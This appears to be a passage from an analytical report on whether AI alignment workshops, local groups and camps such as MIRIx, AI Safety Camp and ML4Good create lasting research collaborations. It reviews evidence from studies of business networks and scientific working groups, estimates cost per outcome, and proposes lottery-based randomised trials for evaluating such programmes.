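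The Human-Aligned AI Summer School has run since 2018 and held its sixth edition in July 2026. *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2026* links to an archive of recorded talks from earlier years. The organisers do not appear to have published outcomes for participants, and because the school focuses on teaching, joint papers would only partly measure its success.

PIBBSS, which brings researchers from fields such as biology and the social sciences into alignment, has published more detailed reviews, but they cover its summer fellowships rather than its retreats. PIBBSS deliberately left the fellows' research outputs out of its review of the first fellowship. In its review of the 2024 fellowship, it praises the research, but that programme ran from June to September. Neither review can show what a few days at a retreat add.

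### Rare successes and forgotten failures

Wache gives a good argument for holding such events despite the thin evidence. Wache calls networking "relatively hits-based", meaning that most new contacts make little difference, but one good collaborator or opportunity can make a large one. Even a researcher who knows 200 people in the field could benefit from meeting ten more if one of them is the right partner. Retreats also make it easier to find out whether someone is, because arranging a call with a stranger takes an introduction and a reason, whereas at a retreat people can walk over, talk for five minutes and leave if nothing comes of it.

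This fits the Harvard experiment, where the estimated benefit came from about eight pairs. A single lasting alignment partnership could be valuable enough to justify a workshop, even if the other participants only make a few new acquaintances.

The same argument makes failure hard to recognise, because when an event produces no successful team, its organisers can say that the next one might. Successful teams remember where they met and mention it in acknowledgements and interviews, but people rarely write about collaborations they planned at an event and then abandoned. Because so few organisers publish follow-up data, one has to select events that have well-known outputs, which makes the success rate look higher than it is.

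MIRI lists 25 workshops between April 2013 and July 2018, and its descriptions name a finished research paper for only one, the April 2013 workshop. That understates what the others achieved, because several led to technical reports or forum posts, and later papers may have grown out of them. The workshops also differed greatly in length and purpose, so one in 25 is not an estimate of the chance that a workshop will produce a team.

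The robust cooperation paper was not a typical result. Three of its six authors also attended the July workshop, if the participant list is correct, and worked on related problems there. MIRI judged that this workshop made less progress per day than the April one. The July workshop's main result, about a limit on how well a probability distribution can learn mathematical truths, is described as "still being written up" in the list of workshops, which runs to 2018.

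## Do repeated meetings and local series do more than a single event?

A workshop lets people find out who else works on a problem and whether they get on. After most events, participants have to keep their projects going on their own. The Innovation Lab teams, for example, went home after five days with a small grant at most. If projects end because teammates drift apart, regular meetings should help, since they set deadlines and let people see who keeps promises.

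Many scientific partnerships begin among people who see each other often. In a survey of scientists described in *Why and Wherefore of Increased Scientific Collaboration*, most collaborators had first met while working at the same institution. But colleagues also share equipment, students and funding, so the survey doesn't show how much regular contact contributes to collaboration.

A disadvantage of local series is that they draw on few people. Suppose that one in 40 alignment researchers would make a good partner for a particular newcomer. A local group of ten offers nine candidates and about a 20 percent chance that at least one is suitable. Meeting the same nine people every month for a year doesn't change that chance, whereas a workshop of 60 people raises it to 78 percent. Group size matters less in a large field. The Harvard experiment drew on hundreds of medical researchers who already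 worked near one another, but few cities have that many people in alignment.

### A trial of monthly meetings

Cai and Szeidl (2018), in *Interfirm Relationships and Business Performance*, tested repeated meetings among managers of small, young firms. In 2013 they worked with a government agency in Nanchang, China, to invite managers to join business associations. They selected 2,820 of the interested firms and randomly assigned 1,500 to associations and the other 1,320 to a control group.

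Each association had about ten managers, who met monthly for a year. They usually took turns hosting, and each host showed the others around the firm before the group spent several hours discussing loans, suppliers, hiring and similar matters. Attendance averaged 87 percent. Managers had an incentive to attend, because those who came to at least ten of the 12 meetings and answered the surveys received a certificate that improved their access to some government services. Control firms could earn the certificate just by answering the surveys.

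The meetings raised sales by an estimated 8.1 percent in the first year and 10.3 percent in the year after they ended. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the standard errors imply 95 percent intervals of about 1 to 16 percent and 0 to 21 percent. Profits and the numbers of clients and suppliers also rose, and managers reported better management practices. Workers at a sample of the firms noticed improvements too, which makes it less likely that managers were only saying what the researchers wanted to hear.

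Halfway through the year, Cai and Szeidl randomly assigned 466 of the managers to additional groups of about ten people, each of which met only once. They could then compare how many business partners each manager had in the monthly group and in the one-time group.

| Average per manager | Group that met once | Additional number in the monthly group, first year | Additional number in the monthly group, following year |
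|---|---|---|---|
| Members doing business with the manager | 0.30 | 1.16 | 1.28 |
| Members who referred a partner or employee to the manager | 0.08 | 2.18 | 2.40 |

Each manager therefore did business with about 1.5 people from the monthly group, compared with 0.3 from the group they met only once. Managers also said they would entrust nearly four times as much money to a member of the monthly group. Cai and Szeidl conclude that a lack of trust keeps suitable partners apart. If managers had only needed to learn that the others existed, one meeting should have worked as well as 12.

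However, 12 meetings produced only about five times as many business partners as one meeting. An organiser with 12 evenings available might create more partnerships by inviting new people each time, at least until participants could not take on more partners. The comparison also put the single meeting at a disadvantage, because the managers had already spent about six months with their monthly groups and had less time to follow up new contacts before the first survey.

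But managers received referrals from about 27 times as many people in the monthly group, far more than 12 meetings would explain if each contributed equally. Perhaps people will try a small deal with someone they have met once, but want to know someone better before recommending them. The equivalent in alignment would be recommending someone to a mentor or an employer.

The ties lasted after the programme ended. In the following year, 57 percent of managers met someone from their group at least once a month on average, and 81 percent did so at least every two months. Managers also had slightly more active business partners in the group than before. The final survey took place about two years after the first meeting, so this result is close to the standard for a lasting collaboration. But the averages don't show whether the same pairs were still working together, because some managers could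 have replaced one partner with another.

Only about a quarter of the increase in clients and suppliers came from within the groups. Similarly, participants in the CeMENT mentoring workshop gained coauthors, but almost none of those coauthors came from the workshop. In both cases, counting only partnerships between participants would miss much of the benefit.

### From managers to researchers

Some of these results probably apply to researchers. The managers had volunteered, few had done business with one another before, and their firms were only about two years old on average. Many people at alignment events are similarly keen and inexperienced, and have few contacts.

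Who was in the group also mattered. Managers whose peers ran firms 10 percent larger gained about 1 percent more in sales. Larger firms may have had better managers or more useful contacts, so a local alignment group of only beginners may achieve less than one with an experienced researcher.

Competition made managers less willing to share information. Cai and Szeidl told randomly chosen managers about a government grant and checked who applied. In groups with few competing firms, managers who had not been told about the grant were 41 percentage points more likely to apply if someone else in their group had been told. In groups with many competitors, the difference was only 20 points. Competition had no such effect on news of a personal savings product, which could not help a rival's business. Alignment researchers who want the same grants or jobs may also keep useful information to themselves.

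Researchers might not form as many partnerships as the firms did. The average firm had 46 clients and 16 suppliers and could try out a new one with one small order, while a researcher has time for only a few projects, each of which may take months.

Nanchang also had far more potential participants. About 5,400 firms wanted to join, and the experiment filled roughly 150 groups. The provincial agency later extended the programme to another 5,000 firms, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Networking to Improve Business Performance in China*. Few if any cities could fill 150 groups with alignment researchers. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens when suitable people keep meeting than of whether a local series can find enough of them.

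### Scientific working groups

Ecologists have long combined residential workshops with repeated contact. The National Center for Ecological Analysis and Synthesis (NCEAS), which opened in the United States in 1995, pays for working groups to meet and analyse existing data. *Do synthesis centers synthesize?* describes it as the first of the "synthesis centers", of which there are now more than a dozen.

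Specht and Crowston (2022), in *Interdisciplinary collaboration from diverse science teams can produce significant outcomes*, studied 22 working groups at two such centres and a related data project. A group may meet for up to a week at a time, often every six to 12 months, with support for at most four years. Members have jobs elsewhere and receive no salary for the work. They agree on what to produce, divide up the tasks, and review progress at the start of the next meeting. Members who don't do their share may become isolated.

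This is roughly what Hawk and colleagues thought the Innovation Lab teams lacked. By 2007, 157 groups had finished their work at NCEAS and produced almost 2,000 publications, or about 13 per group, according to *Gender-Heterogeneous Working Groups Produce Higher Quality Science*. But each group began with one or more scientists who proposed a project and invited the other members once NCEAS had agreed to fund it. Many of them would presumably have written some papers on the subject anyway.

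Working groups may also help people who live far apart. In *Collaboration and Productivity in Scientific Synthesis*, Hampton and Parker (2011) found that collaboration between institutions, which normally makes scientists less productive, was associated with higher productivity in these groups. They also concluded that taking part made scientists more likely to collaborate. An alignment team formed at an international workshop also has members at several institutions, so occasional week-long reunions might suit it better than a local series.

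A convincing comparison group is harder to find. *Working groups, gender, and publication impact of Canada's ecology and evolution faculty* (2025) examines 1,244 academics, of whom 183 had published at least one paper from a working group. It uses the H-index, which is 20 for someone with 20 papers cited at least 20 times each. Researchers with a higher H-index were more likely to join a working group, so the study compares how fast each participant's H-index grew before and after their first working-group paper. Growth was 14 percent faster afterwards.

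Using people as their own comparison group removes the effect of permanent differences in talent but not of timing, because scientists may receive more invitations just as their careers are taking off. The "after" period also begins with a publication, so people whose groups never published are not counted as participants. Papers from working groups receive three to five times as many citations as other papers, so they could raise someone's H-index even if the group never worked together again.

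Bishop, Huck and colleagues (2014) report in *Impacts of an interdisciplinary research center on participant publication and collaboration patterns* that joining another centre had a significant positive effect on collaboration. They interviewed the participants whose habits had changed most, and these participants credited good leadership, a positive atmosphere, work in smaller groups, and the chance to collaborate with people they would not otherwise have met. These explanations are plausible, but participants who had gained little might have described the same conditions.

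Specht and Crowston found that more diverse groups tended to publish more, by combining ideas from more fields, but their members were less satisfied and considered their group less effective. The researchers chose groups partly on a centre director's advice and partly by how many members answered the survey, so groups that disbanded early were probably less likely to be included.

A better test of lasting collaboration would be to count how many members of a working group still published together after the centre stopped paying for meetings. Rejected proposals could provide an imperfect comparison, because their leaders would often not have invited a full team yet.

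### An annual meeting and a funded cluster

A series can also meet once a year with a changing group of people. Kwok, Porter and colleagues (2018), in *The collaborative effect of scientific meetings*, studied an annual symposium on the genetics of milk between 2004 and 2015. Each edition had about 70 to 120 participants, around 40 of them new. The organisers paid for the symposium but funded no research, so grants from them can't explain any later collaborations.

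In 2004 the average symposium participant had published with 0.16 other participants. By 2012 the average was four. At first, most joint work took place within separate national networks, but by 2010 these had merged into one. The researchers counted all earlier joint papers, so the number of links between the same people could only grow, with or without the symposium. The results are therefore weak evidence that a community needs five or six annual meetings to form.

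Kwok and colleagues also compared participants with other milk scientists who had published the same number of papers in the year of the participant's first symposium. Participants gained more collaborators afterwards, but the difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.045). Because the typical participant had published nothing on milk beforehand, many were probably entering the field and would have found collaborators there anyway. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that the symposium may have attracted productive people rather than made them productive. They did not compare people who came once with people who returned. That comparison would have been more informative about repetition, although people who return are likely to be those already collaborating.

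There is stronger evidence that sustained support for a local community leads to more joint work. *Stimulating Collaborations* (Carayol, Henry and Lanoë, 2022) studied a French programme that funded clusters of laboratories working on a common theme. The government accepted 171 of 436 proposals. The study used the reviewers' grades to identify clusters that had narrowly won or narrowly lost, then compared how the two groups changed over time in a difference-in-differences analysis.

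Winning increased collaborations within a cluster by 16 percent on average, and by up to 30 percent several years later. Members formed new partnerships and also worked more with existing partners. The estimate covers everyone in the participating laboratories, including people who took no part in the cluster's activities, so the effect on active members was probably larger.

The programme also changed what people worked on. Researchers who had not previously worked on a cluster's theme collaborated more with those who had, and published 22 percent more papers that used at least one of its keywords. This is encouraging for alignment funders who want to attract machine learning researchers already working near an alignment group.

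But the average cluster received €8.8 million. Managers of 12 clusters mentioned joint seminars, shared facilities and jointly supervised doctoral students. Many clusters also offered internal grants that required applicants from at least two laboratories, which would increase collaboration even if the seminars had no effect. Carayol and colleagues found no clear effect on the number of publications, adjusted for quality, although their estimates were imprecise. The programme shows that money and regular contact together can change who works with whom, but a monthly meeting with little funding may do much less.

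### MIRIx and other local alignment groups

MIRIx was the clearest attempt to build a network of local alignment workshops. MIRI paid the basic expenses of outside groups, hoping to introduce more people to AI safety and to find researchers to hire or invite to its main workshops. Its stated aims did not include lasting collaboration within the groups.

MIRI let each group choose its own format. A MIRIx workshop could be anything from a few friends reading papers together, sketching ideas on a whiteboard and going out for dinner, to a group spending several days on a particular research problem. The number of groups is therefore a poor measure of how much research took place.

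The programme's page lists 15 groups in ten countries, including ones in Kagoshima, Japan, and Fort Collins, Colorado, which illustrates how scattered people in the field were. Twelve had only one named contact, so each of those could easily have ended if that person left.

At least one group had already lapsed by March 2019, when MIRI (2019) announced that a small group in Seattle was restarting and that someone was setting up a new one in Irvine, California. The list of 15 includes Seattle but not Irvine, so either the Irvine group did not last or nobody added it. MIRI discontinued the programme as of 2024, and its page gives neither a reason nor the number of groups still meeting by then.

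MIRI does not appear to have published attendance figures or a list of what the groups produced. The list of contacts includes Vladimir Mikulik, in Oxford, who was also involved in MIRI's 2018 residential summer programme and later co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*. The list doesn't show whether he was involved in the local group or the programme first, or whether the Oxford group contributed to the paper.

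One MIRIx workshop went beyond reading and aimed to develop a technical agenda for AI safety. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a former research centre at Oxford University, hosted it. The eight participants, who included Paul Christiano, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, produced research ideas and comments on existing topics. Three of the eight worked at FHI and several others already worked on closely related subjects, so any later collaboration between them would be weak evidence that the workshop had an effect.

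Participants in a project group need a question they can work on. At an alignment weekend organised by Aiden Ament, most participants were students or early-career professionals, and all had some experience of research, AI safety and machine learning. The organisers paired people with similar interests and left most of the time free for work. The pairs could discuss their proposals with a researcher from MIRI, and they presented their progress on the last day. After a weekend like this, two people know much more about each other as possible partners than they would after discussing a paper, and they have work to continue at a second meeting.

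Reading groups are easier to run because newcomers can join at any time and members can miss a week without disrupting the group. They can also be good at recruitment, as Coefficient Giving's survey on career influences suggests for university groups. But a reading group can meet for years without anyone starting a project, so its age and attendance don't measure collaboration.

Shared offices such as LISA, in London, provide more contact than a monthly group and attract people who already work in the field. These offices may therefore do more for collaboration, but they are practical only in cities with enough alignment researchers to fill the desks.

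### A camp with and without follow-up

If regular meetings followed a residential workshop, participants could choose partners from a large international group and then have a reason to keep in touch with them.

MATS's extension phase serves a similar purpose, as did the decision theory mailing list that grew out of a MIRI workshop. But MATS fellows must apply and be selected for the extension, and people choose whether to stay active on a mailing list, so comparing those who continued with those who left would mostly show who was more committed. AI Safety Camp, MATS and ML4Good do not appear to have tested the same program with and without follow-up.

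Cai and Szeidl's experiment comes closer because it compares one meeting with many and randomizes whom each manager met. But every manager attended monthly meetings, so it doesn't show what would happen to people who attended only a single event. The single event was also just one meeting, whereas a week of living together might build much of the trust that took the managers months to develop.

The managers in Nanchang visited one another's firms, but follow-up after an international camp would usually have to be online. Scialog's online meetings were better at forming teams than at building a community, so regular calls may be enough to keep an existing team working towards a deadline but may be less useful for turning other participants into future collaborators.

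## What does a workshop cost per result, and how could an alignment programme test its effect?

The cost per result is the workshop's total cost divided by the number of results that would not have happened without it. Organisers usually know the total cost, but without a comparison group they can only estimate how many results the workshop added.

### The price of a new researcher

Arb Research tried this calculation for AI Safety Camp. The organisers had proposed spending $60,000 to $300,000 a year. Arb assumed 100 participants a year and estimated that 5 to 10 percent would become researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field.

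cost per new researcher = yearly spending / (participants × share converted)

The table adds the lowest and highest conversion rates in Arb's data.

| Yearly spending | 1.6% converted | 5% converted | 10% converted | 20.8% converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $37,500 | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,900 |
| $300,000 | $187,500 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $14,400 |

Arb's summary gives a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000, within a full range of $6,000 to $60,000. The narrower range pairs the small budget with the low conversion rate and the large budget with the high one. That makes sense only if spending more converts more people, and Arb offers no evidence that it does.

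Within that range, spending affects the cost per result most, because it varies fivefold while the conversion rate varies only twofold. But the organisers can choose a budget and look up what they spent, whereas nobody knows the conversion rate, and the lowest and highest figures for it in Arb's data differ by a factor of 13.

Paying participants accounts for most of the difference in spending. In an appeal for its eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp estimated that it could run 35 projects for $70,000, and that with another $230,000 it could pay stipends and run 40.

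The calculation leaves out participants' time. If 100 people work ten hours a week for 13 weeks, they put in about six and a half years of full-time work. Arb found that grants for learning AI safety skills averaged $53,000 a year. At that rate, the participants' time would be worth about $345,000, more than the camp's largest budget.

Arb used the same $53,000 to argue that the camp is good value, since the camp costs less per new researcher even if every training grant of that size produces one. However, Arb acknowledges that the camp comes earlier in a career. Someone who chooses alignment because of the camp may then need a training grant as well, so a funder could pay for both.

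### The price of a lasting collaboration

Arb's figures measure the cost per career change, not per lasting collaboration. A retreat for established alignment researchers could start several lasting collaborations without adding anyone to the field.

The closest figure for AI Safety Camp is based on the two survey respondents who reported new collaborations unrelated to their camp projects. If survey respondents were typical of all participants, about eight in 100 participants would form such a collaboration, costing $7,200 to $36,000 each. If only those two of the roughly 250 participants did, the cost would be $75,000 to $374,000 each. Both estimates assume that the collaborations lasted and would not have happened without the camp.

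Few residential alignment events publish their budgets. According to Oliveira, an ML4Good camp costs about €30,000, or €1,500 for each of its roughly 20 participants. Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective* reports a total cost of $229,726 for a broader programme on doing good that included AI risk. That is about $11,000 for each of the 21 people who finished, but it paid for six months of mentoring and coaching as well as four residential weekends.

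Suppose that an ML4Good camp cost €30,000 and that seven of its 20 participants later had a new lasting collaborator. That is about €4,300 for each of the seven. If four of them would have found a collaborator anyway, the camp made the difference for only three, at €10,000 each. An organiser without a comparison group would report the €4,300 figure.

### The dispute over funding AI Safety Camp

In early 2024, AI Safety Camp's organisers said they would have to suspend the programme unless donors paid for another edition. They were running the ninth edition as volunteers. They had also frozen $255,000 of earlier funding from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in case the bankrupt company reclaimed it. A grantmaker who assessed the camp for an earlier round had found few of the proposed projects promising and recommended against funding it.

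One critic pointed out that only two papers on the camp's publication list dated from 2022 or later, and that neither had appeared at a leading conference. The critic also argued that a few people produce most of the valuable research, so funders should judge the camp by the total value of its alumni's work rather than by how many of them enter the field.

The organisers replied that the list covered only papers from camp projects, and that most of the camp's value came from what participants learned and did later. A supportive alumnus added that the list had only eight papers, so the rate had hardly fallen since the years when people considered the camp a success. The organisers agreed that impact was concentrated and said some alumni had been very successful, but they were less sure that those alumni had needed the camp.

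Paper counts are a poor measure of a part-time camp for beginners, but the camp's own records fit the critic's point about concentration. AI Safety Camp lists $1.4 million in later grants to 11 project teams, up from the $600,000 in Arb's assessment. Three of the teams received 83 percent of the money. Nine of the 11 came from the first eight editions, which had 74 teams, so about one in eight of those teams is known to have won a grant. Four teams won more than one grant, which suggests that their projects lasted, though not necessarily with the same members.

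AI Safety Camp survived, and its eleventh edition went ahead as it had announced. Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp* lists a 2025 award of $90,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on long-term risks, plus up to $110,000 to match other donations.

In January 2026, Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* was seeking $90,000 on the funding site Manifund and had raised nothing there with 41 days left. A fuller appeal by AI Safety Camp put basic costs at up to $126,000, which would be $12,600 to $25,200 per new researcher on Arb's assumptions. A later version offered up to $50,000 in remaining matching funds, so donors had apparently used about $60,000 of the $110,000 by then.

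### A lottery among qualified applicants

A randomised trial could show how many lasting collaborations a workshop adds, which better accounting will not do. The organisers would first reject unsuitable applicants, then assign places by lottery among those who qualified.

The main outcome should be whether each person has a new lasting collaborator in alignment research, wherever they met. People who lose the draw can't meet anyone at the workshop, so counting only partnerships between participants would guarantee a difference between the groups. Counting partners from anywhere also shows whether the workshop merely replaced collaborations people would have formed elsewhere.

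Suppose that 20 percent of the people who lose the draw find such a collaborator, and the organisers want to be able to detect a rise to 35 percent. By convention, a trial should have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size (its power) and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if there is no effect (its significance level). The number of people needed in each group is

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

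Here *p*₁ is 0.20, *p*₂ is 0.35, and *p̄* is their average, 0.275. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

- The first term is 1.96 × √0.399, or 1.238.
- The second term is 0.84 × √0.388, or 0.523.
- Their sum is 1.761, and its square is 3.10.
- Dividing by 0.15², or 0.0225, gives 137.8.

The trial therefore needs 138 people in each group, or 276 in total. A workshop with 20 places would have to pool several cohorts, each with 20 winners and 20 losers:

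| Cohorts pooled | People in each group | Chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18% |
| 3 | 60 | 45% |
| 5 | 100 | 66% |
| 7 | 140 | 81% |

An organiser who ran the trial once and found no effect would have learned very little. Running seven cohorts would take most workshops years, but ML4Good planned 12 camps in a single year. Several organisers could also pool their results if they measured the same outcomes. Each cohort needs its own random draw, and the analysis should compare applicants who won a place with those who lost in the same draw, since applicants and job prospects change from year to year. The pooled result is an average, so it could hide one excellent workshop among several useless ones.

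A rise of 15 points is optimistic, since only about 5 percent of women who attended the CeMENT mentoring workshop published with someone they had met there. Detecting a smaller rise would take a much larger trial, with about 294 people per group for a rise from 20 to 30 percent and about 1,094 for a rise from 20 to 25 percent.

The figure of 138 people per group is a minimum. If one winner in ten does not attend, the rise in an intention-to-treat analysis would be only 13.5 points, and the trial would need about 168 people per group. It would need more still if some people could not be traced or if teammates tended to succeed together.

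An alignment programme may find enough applicants more easily than the Innovation Labs, which received only 107 applications for two events. Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship* says that many AI safety programmes accept 1 to 5 percent of applicants. Not everyone turned away would qualify for a lottery, but each programme needs only twice as many qualified applicants as places.

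### Would a lottery waste places?

One objection to a lottery is that it gives some places to weaker applicants. Ryan Kidd of MATS made this argument in reply to *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an audit of 17 programmes by an evaluation specialist. Kidd thinks every cohort matters because advanced AI may be only a few years away. MATS also relies on volunteer mentors who choose their own fellows, and Kidd expects the best mentors to accept only the strongest applicants. The concern about mentors matters less for a week-long workshop, where nobody has to supervise a participant for months.

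Organisers can avoid turning away their strongest applicants by drawing lots only among borderline ones. For example, they could admit the best 12 outright and choose eight of the next 16 by lot. Little is lost if the ranking is unreliable near the cutoff, and few organisers would claim to know that their 20th applicant is better than their 21st. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers, in which one of the two who later did best had at first seemed below average, though this is one person's retrospective judgement.

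This compromise makes the trial slower. With eight winners and eight losers per cohort, it would need 18 cohorts instead of seven. The trial would also measure the effect only on borderline applicants. Someone who has rated applicants for ML4Good objected that the camps exist mainly for the best three participants, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined. A borderline lottery would exclude those three. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a programme, so the effect on borderline applicants could be larger.

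Either could be right, and a lottery among borderline applicants can't distinguish between them. A funder could use its results to decide whether to pay for more places, but not to judge whether the workshop as a whole is worthwhile. To find that out, organisers would have to include strong applicants in the draw for at least some cohorts.

The ML4Good rater also pointed out that some programmes admit everyone above a fixed standard and adjust the number of places. If 15 people qualify for 25 places, a lottery would leave places empty. Such a programme would have to attract more qualified applicants before it could run a fair lottery.

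Thomas-Walters prefers a regression discontinuity design, which needs no lottery. Evaluators use existing application scores to compare people just above the cutoff with people just below it, and attribute a sudden jump in outcomes at the cutoff to the programme. A programme could do this now with past applicants, subject to privacy rules. Only people near the cutoff provide much information, so this design usually needs considerably more applicants than a lottery. It also works badly where mentors or interviewers override the scores.

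### Who has tried it

Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA, PIBBSS and AI Safety Camp. None had published data on any comparison group, and only two had published the response rate for the survey behind their main claims. The audit prompted ML4Good, which was not among the 17, to publish an assessment with a response rate and a full cost per outcome. ML4Good said it would aim to include rejected applicants or another comparison group with its next cohort.

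The closest thing to a precedent in the alignment community is a 2012 trial by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which later ran summer programmes with MIRI. CFAR randomly admitted 15 applicants to its early workshops on reasoning and kept 17 others as a control group. A year later, there was no visible improvement in income, happiness or exercise, but a trial this small could have detected only a very large effect. CFAR's *2015 Longitudinal Study* went back to surveying only participants. CFAR explained that random admission was expensive because it had to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them out. That is a real problem for a workshop with places to fill, but not for a programme that already turns away qualified people.

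Economists have begun a trial much closer to the one alignment needs. In *Analysis of the Innovation Research Boot Camp*, Jones and Williams (2022) registered a plan to randomly select participants from the qualified applicants to a course on the economics of innovation. The 2022 course lasted a week (NBER's *Innovation Research Boot Camp*, 2022). The outcomes include whether participants write papers with one another, with the teachers, or with people from a larger event that summer. They also include whether participants change their research topics and get academic jobs. Jones and Williams expected to pool several cohorts, as the CeMENT trial did, which is necessary because the course takes only about 25 people (NBER's *Innovation Research Boot Camp 2026*). The registration contains no results.

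Larger lotteries are practical too. TASO's *In person summer schools interim analysis report exploratory outcomes* (2023) describes a British trial in which an outside team randomly assigned applicants to summer schools at five universities and colleges. The researchers planned to use national records to see who went on to university, so that the results would include people who didn't answer a survey.

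Impact Academy used a cheaper comparison, surveying its 30 best rejected applicants who were not already closely involved with effective altruism, the movement behind the programme. By the end, fellows had about 4.5 times as many contacts relevant to doing good as before, while the comparison group had twice as many. Among fellows, 92 percent reported a career change that they thought would do more good, compared with 71 percent of the comparison group. These differences can't be attributed to the programme alone, because the organisers had preferred the fellows and only 14 of the 30 rejected applicants replied. But the rejected applicants' contacts also doubled, so the fellows' increase would have been misleading by itself.

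### Random groups within one event

Organisers who won't use a lottery for admission can still assign participants to groups at random. Thirty people might split into six groups of five and spend a day on a shared problem. This would create 60 pairs who worked in the same group and 375 who did not. Two years later, the organisers would compare the share of pairs of each kind who were working together.

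A computer can account for the overlap between pairs by redrawing the groups thousands of times under the same rules, leaving the real collaborations unchanged, and counting how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the real one. This works only if the organisers actually assign the groups at random and record the draw.

This test costs almost nothing, and organisers don't have to turn anyone away. It still needs several events, because lasting collaborations are rare. If 2 percent of same-group pairs and 0.5 percent of other pairs formed a lasting collaboration, organisers would need roughly seven events of 30 people to detect the difference, and probably more because the pairs share members.

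Like the random room assignment at Harvard, this test can't measure the effect of attending or rule out displacement. A workshop where group assignment made no difference could still be valuable if people found partners over dinner.

The same method could test follow-up support, which Hawk and colleagues recommended for the Innovation Lab teams. Organisers could randomly choose half of the new teams to receive monthly calls and a small grant, then count how many teams in each half were still working together two years later. Seven workshops with six teams each would provide 42 teams, enough to detect only a large effect.

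### What to record, and for whom

Both tests depend on records that organisers have to start keeping before the event.

| When | What to record | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Current collaborators, publications, employer, permission for follow-up | Everyone in the lottery |
| During the event | Group assignments, attendance | Participants |
| Last day | Names of planned partners | Participants |
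| Six months | Names of current partners, joint proposals, other programmes attended | Winners and losers |
| 18 months | Joint papers, code, forum posts, grants and organisations; current job | Winners and losers |
| Two and three years | Joint work still under way, and with whom | Winners and losers |

Collaborators' names are more useful than a count of them, because the evaluator can use the names to check whether each pair has produced anything together and whether they already knew each other. The test of random groups requires the same follow-up for everyone at the event, including people who formed no team.

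Thomas-Walters suggests measuring careers at 18 months. That is too early to identify lasting collaborations, which by definition continue for at least two years. The earlier surveys are still useful because they can show whether teams never formed or formed and then broke up. They can also show whether a workshop helped people find partners sooner, which would be a benefit even if the control group caught up by the third year.

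The organisers should publish their definitions and planned analysis before seeing any results. Whoever searches for papers and code should not know who won the draw. People who don't answer should be looked up in public records, and those who can't be found should be reported as missing, not counted as having no collaborators. Counting missing answers as negative ones was the problem with the Innovation Labs' figures on grant applications.

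People who lose the draw have little reason to reply to follow-ups, so organisers may have to pay them. Impact Academy recommends a $20 gift card. Giving one to all 276 people in the lottery trial at each of the four follow-ups would cost about $22,000, less than the price of one ML4Good camp.
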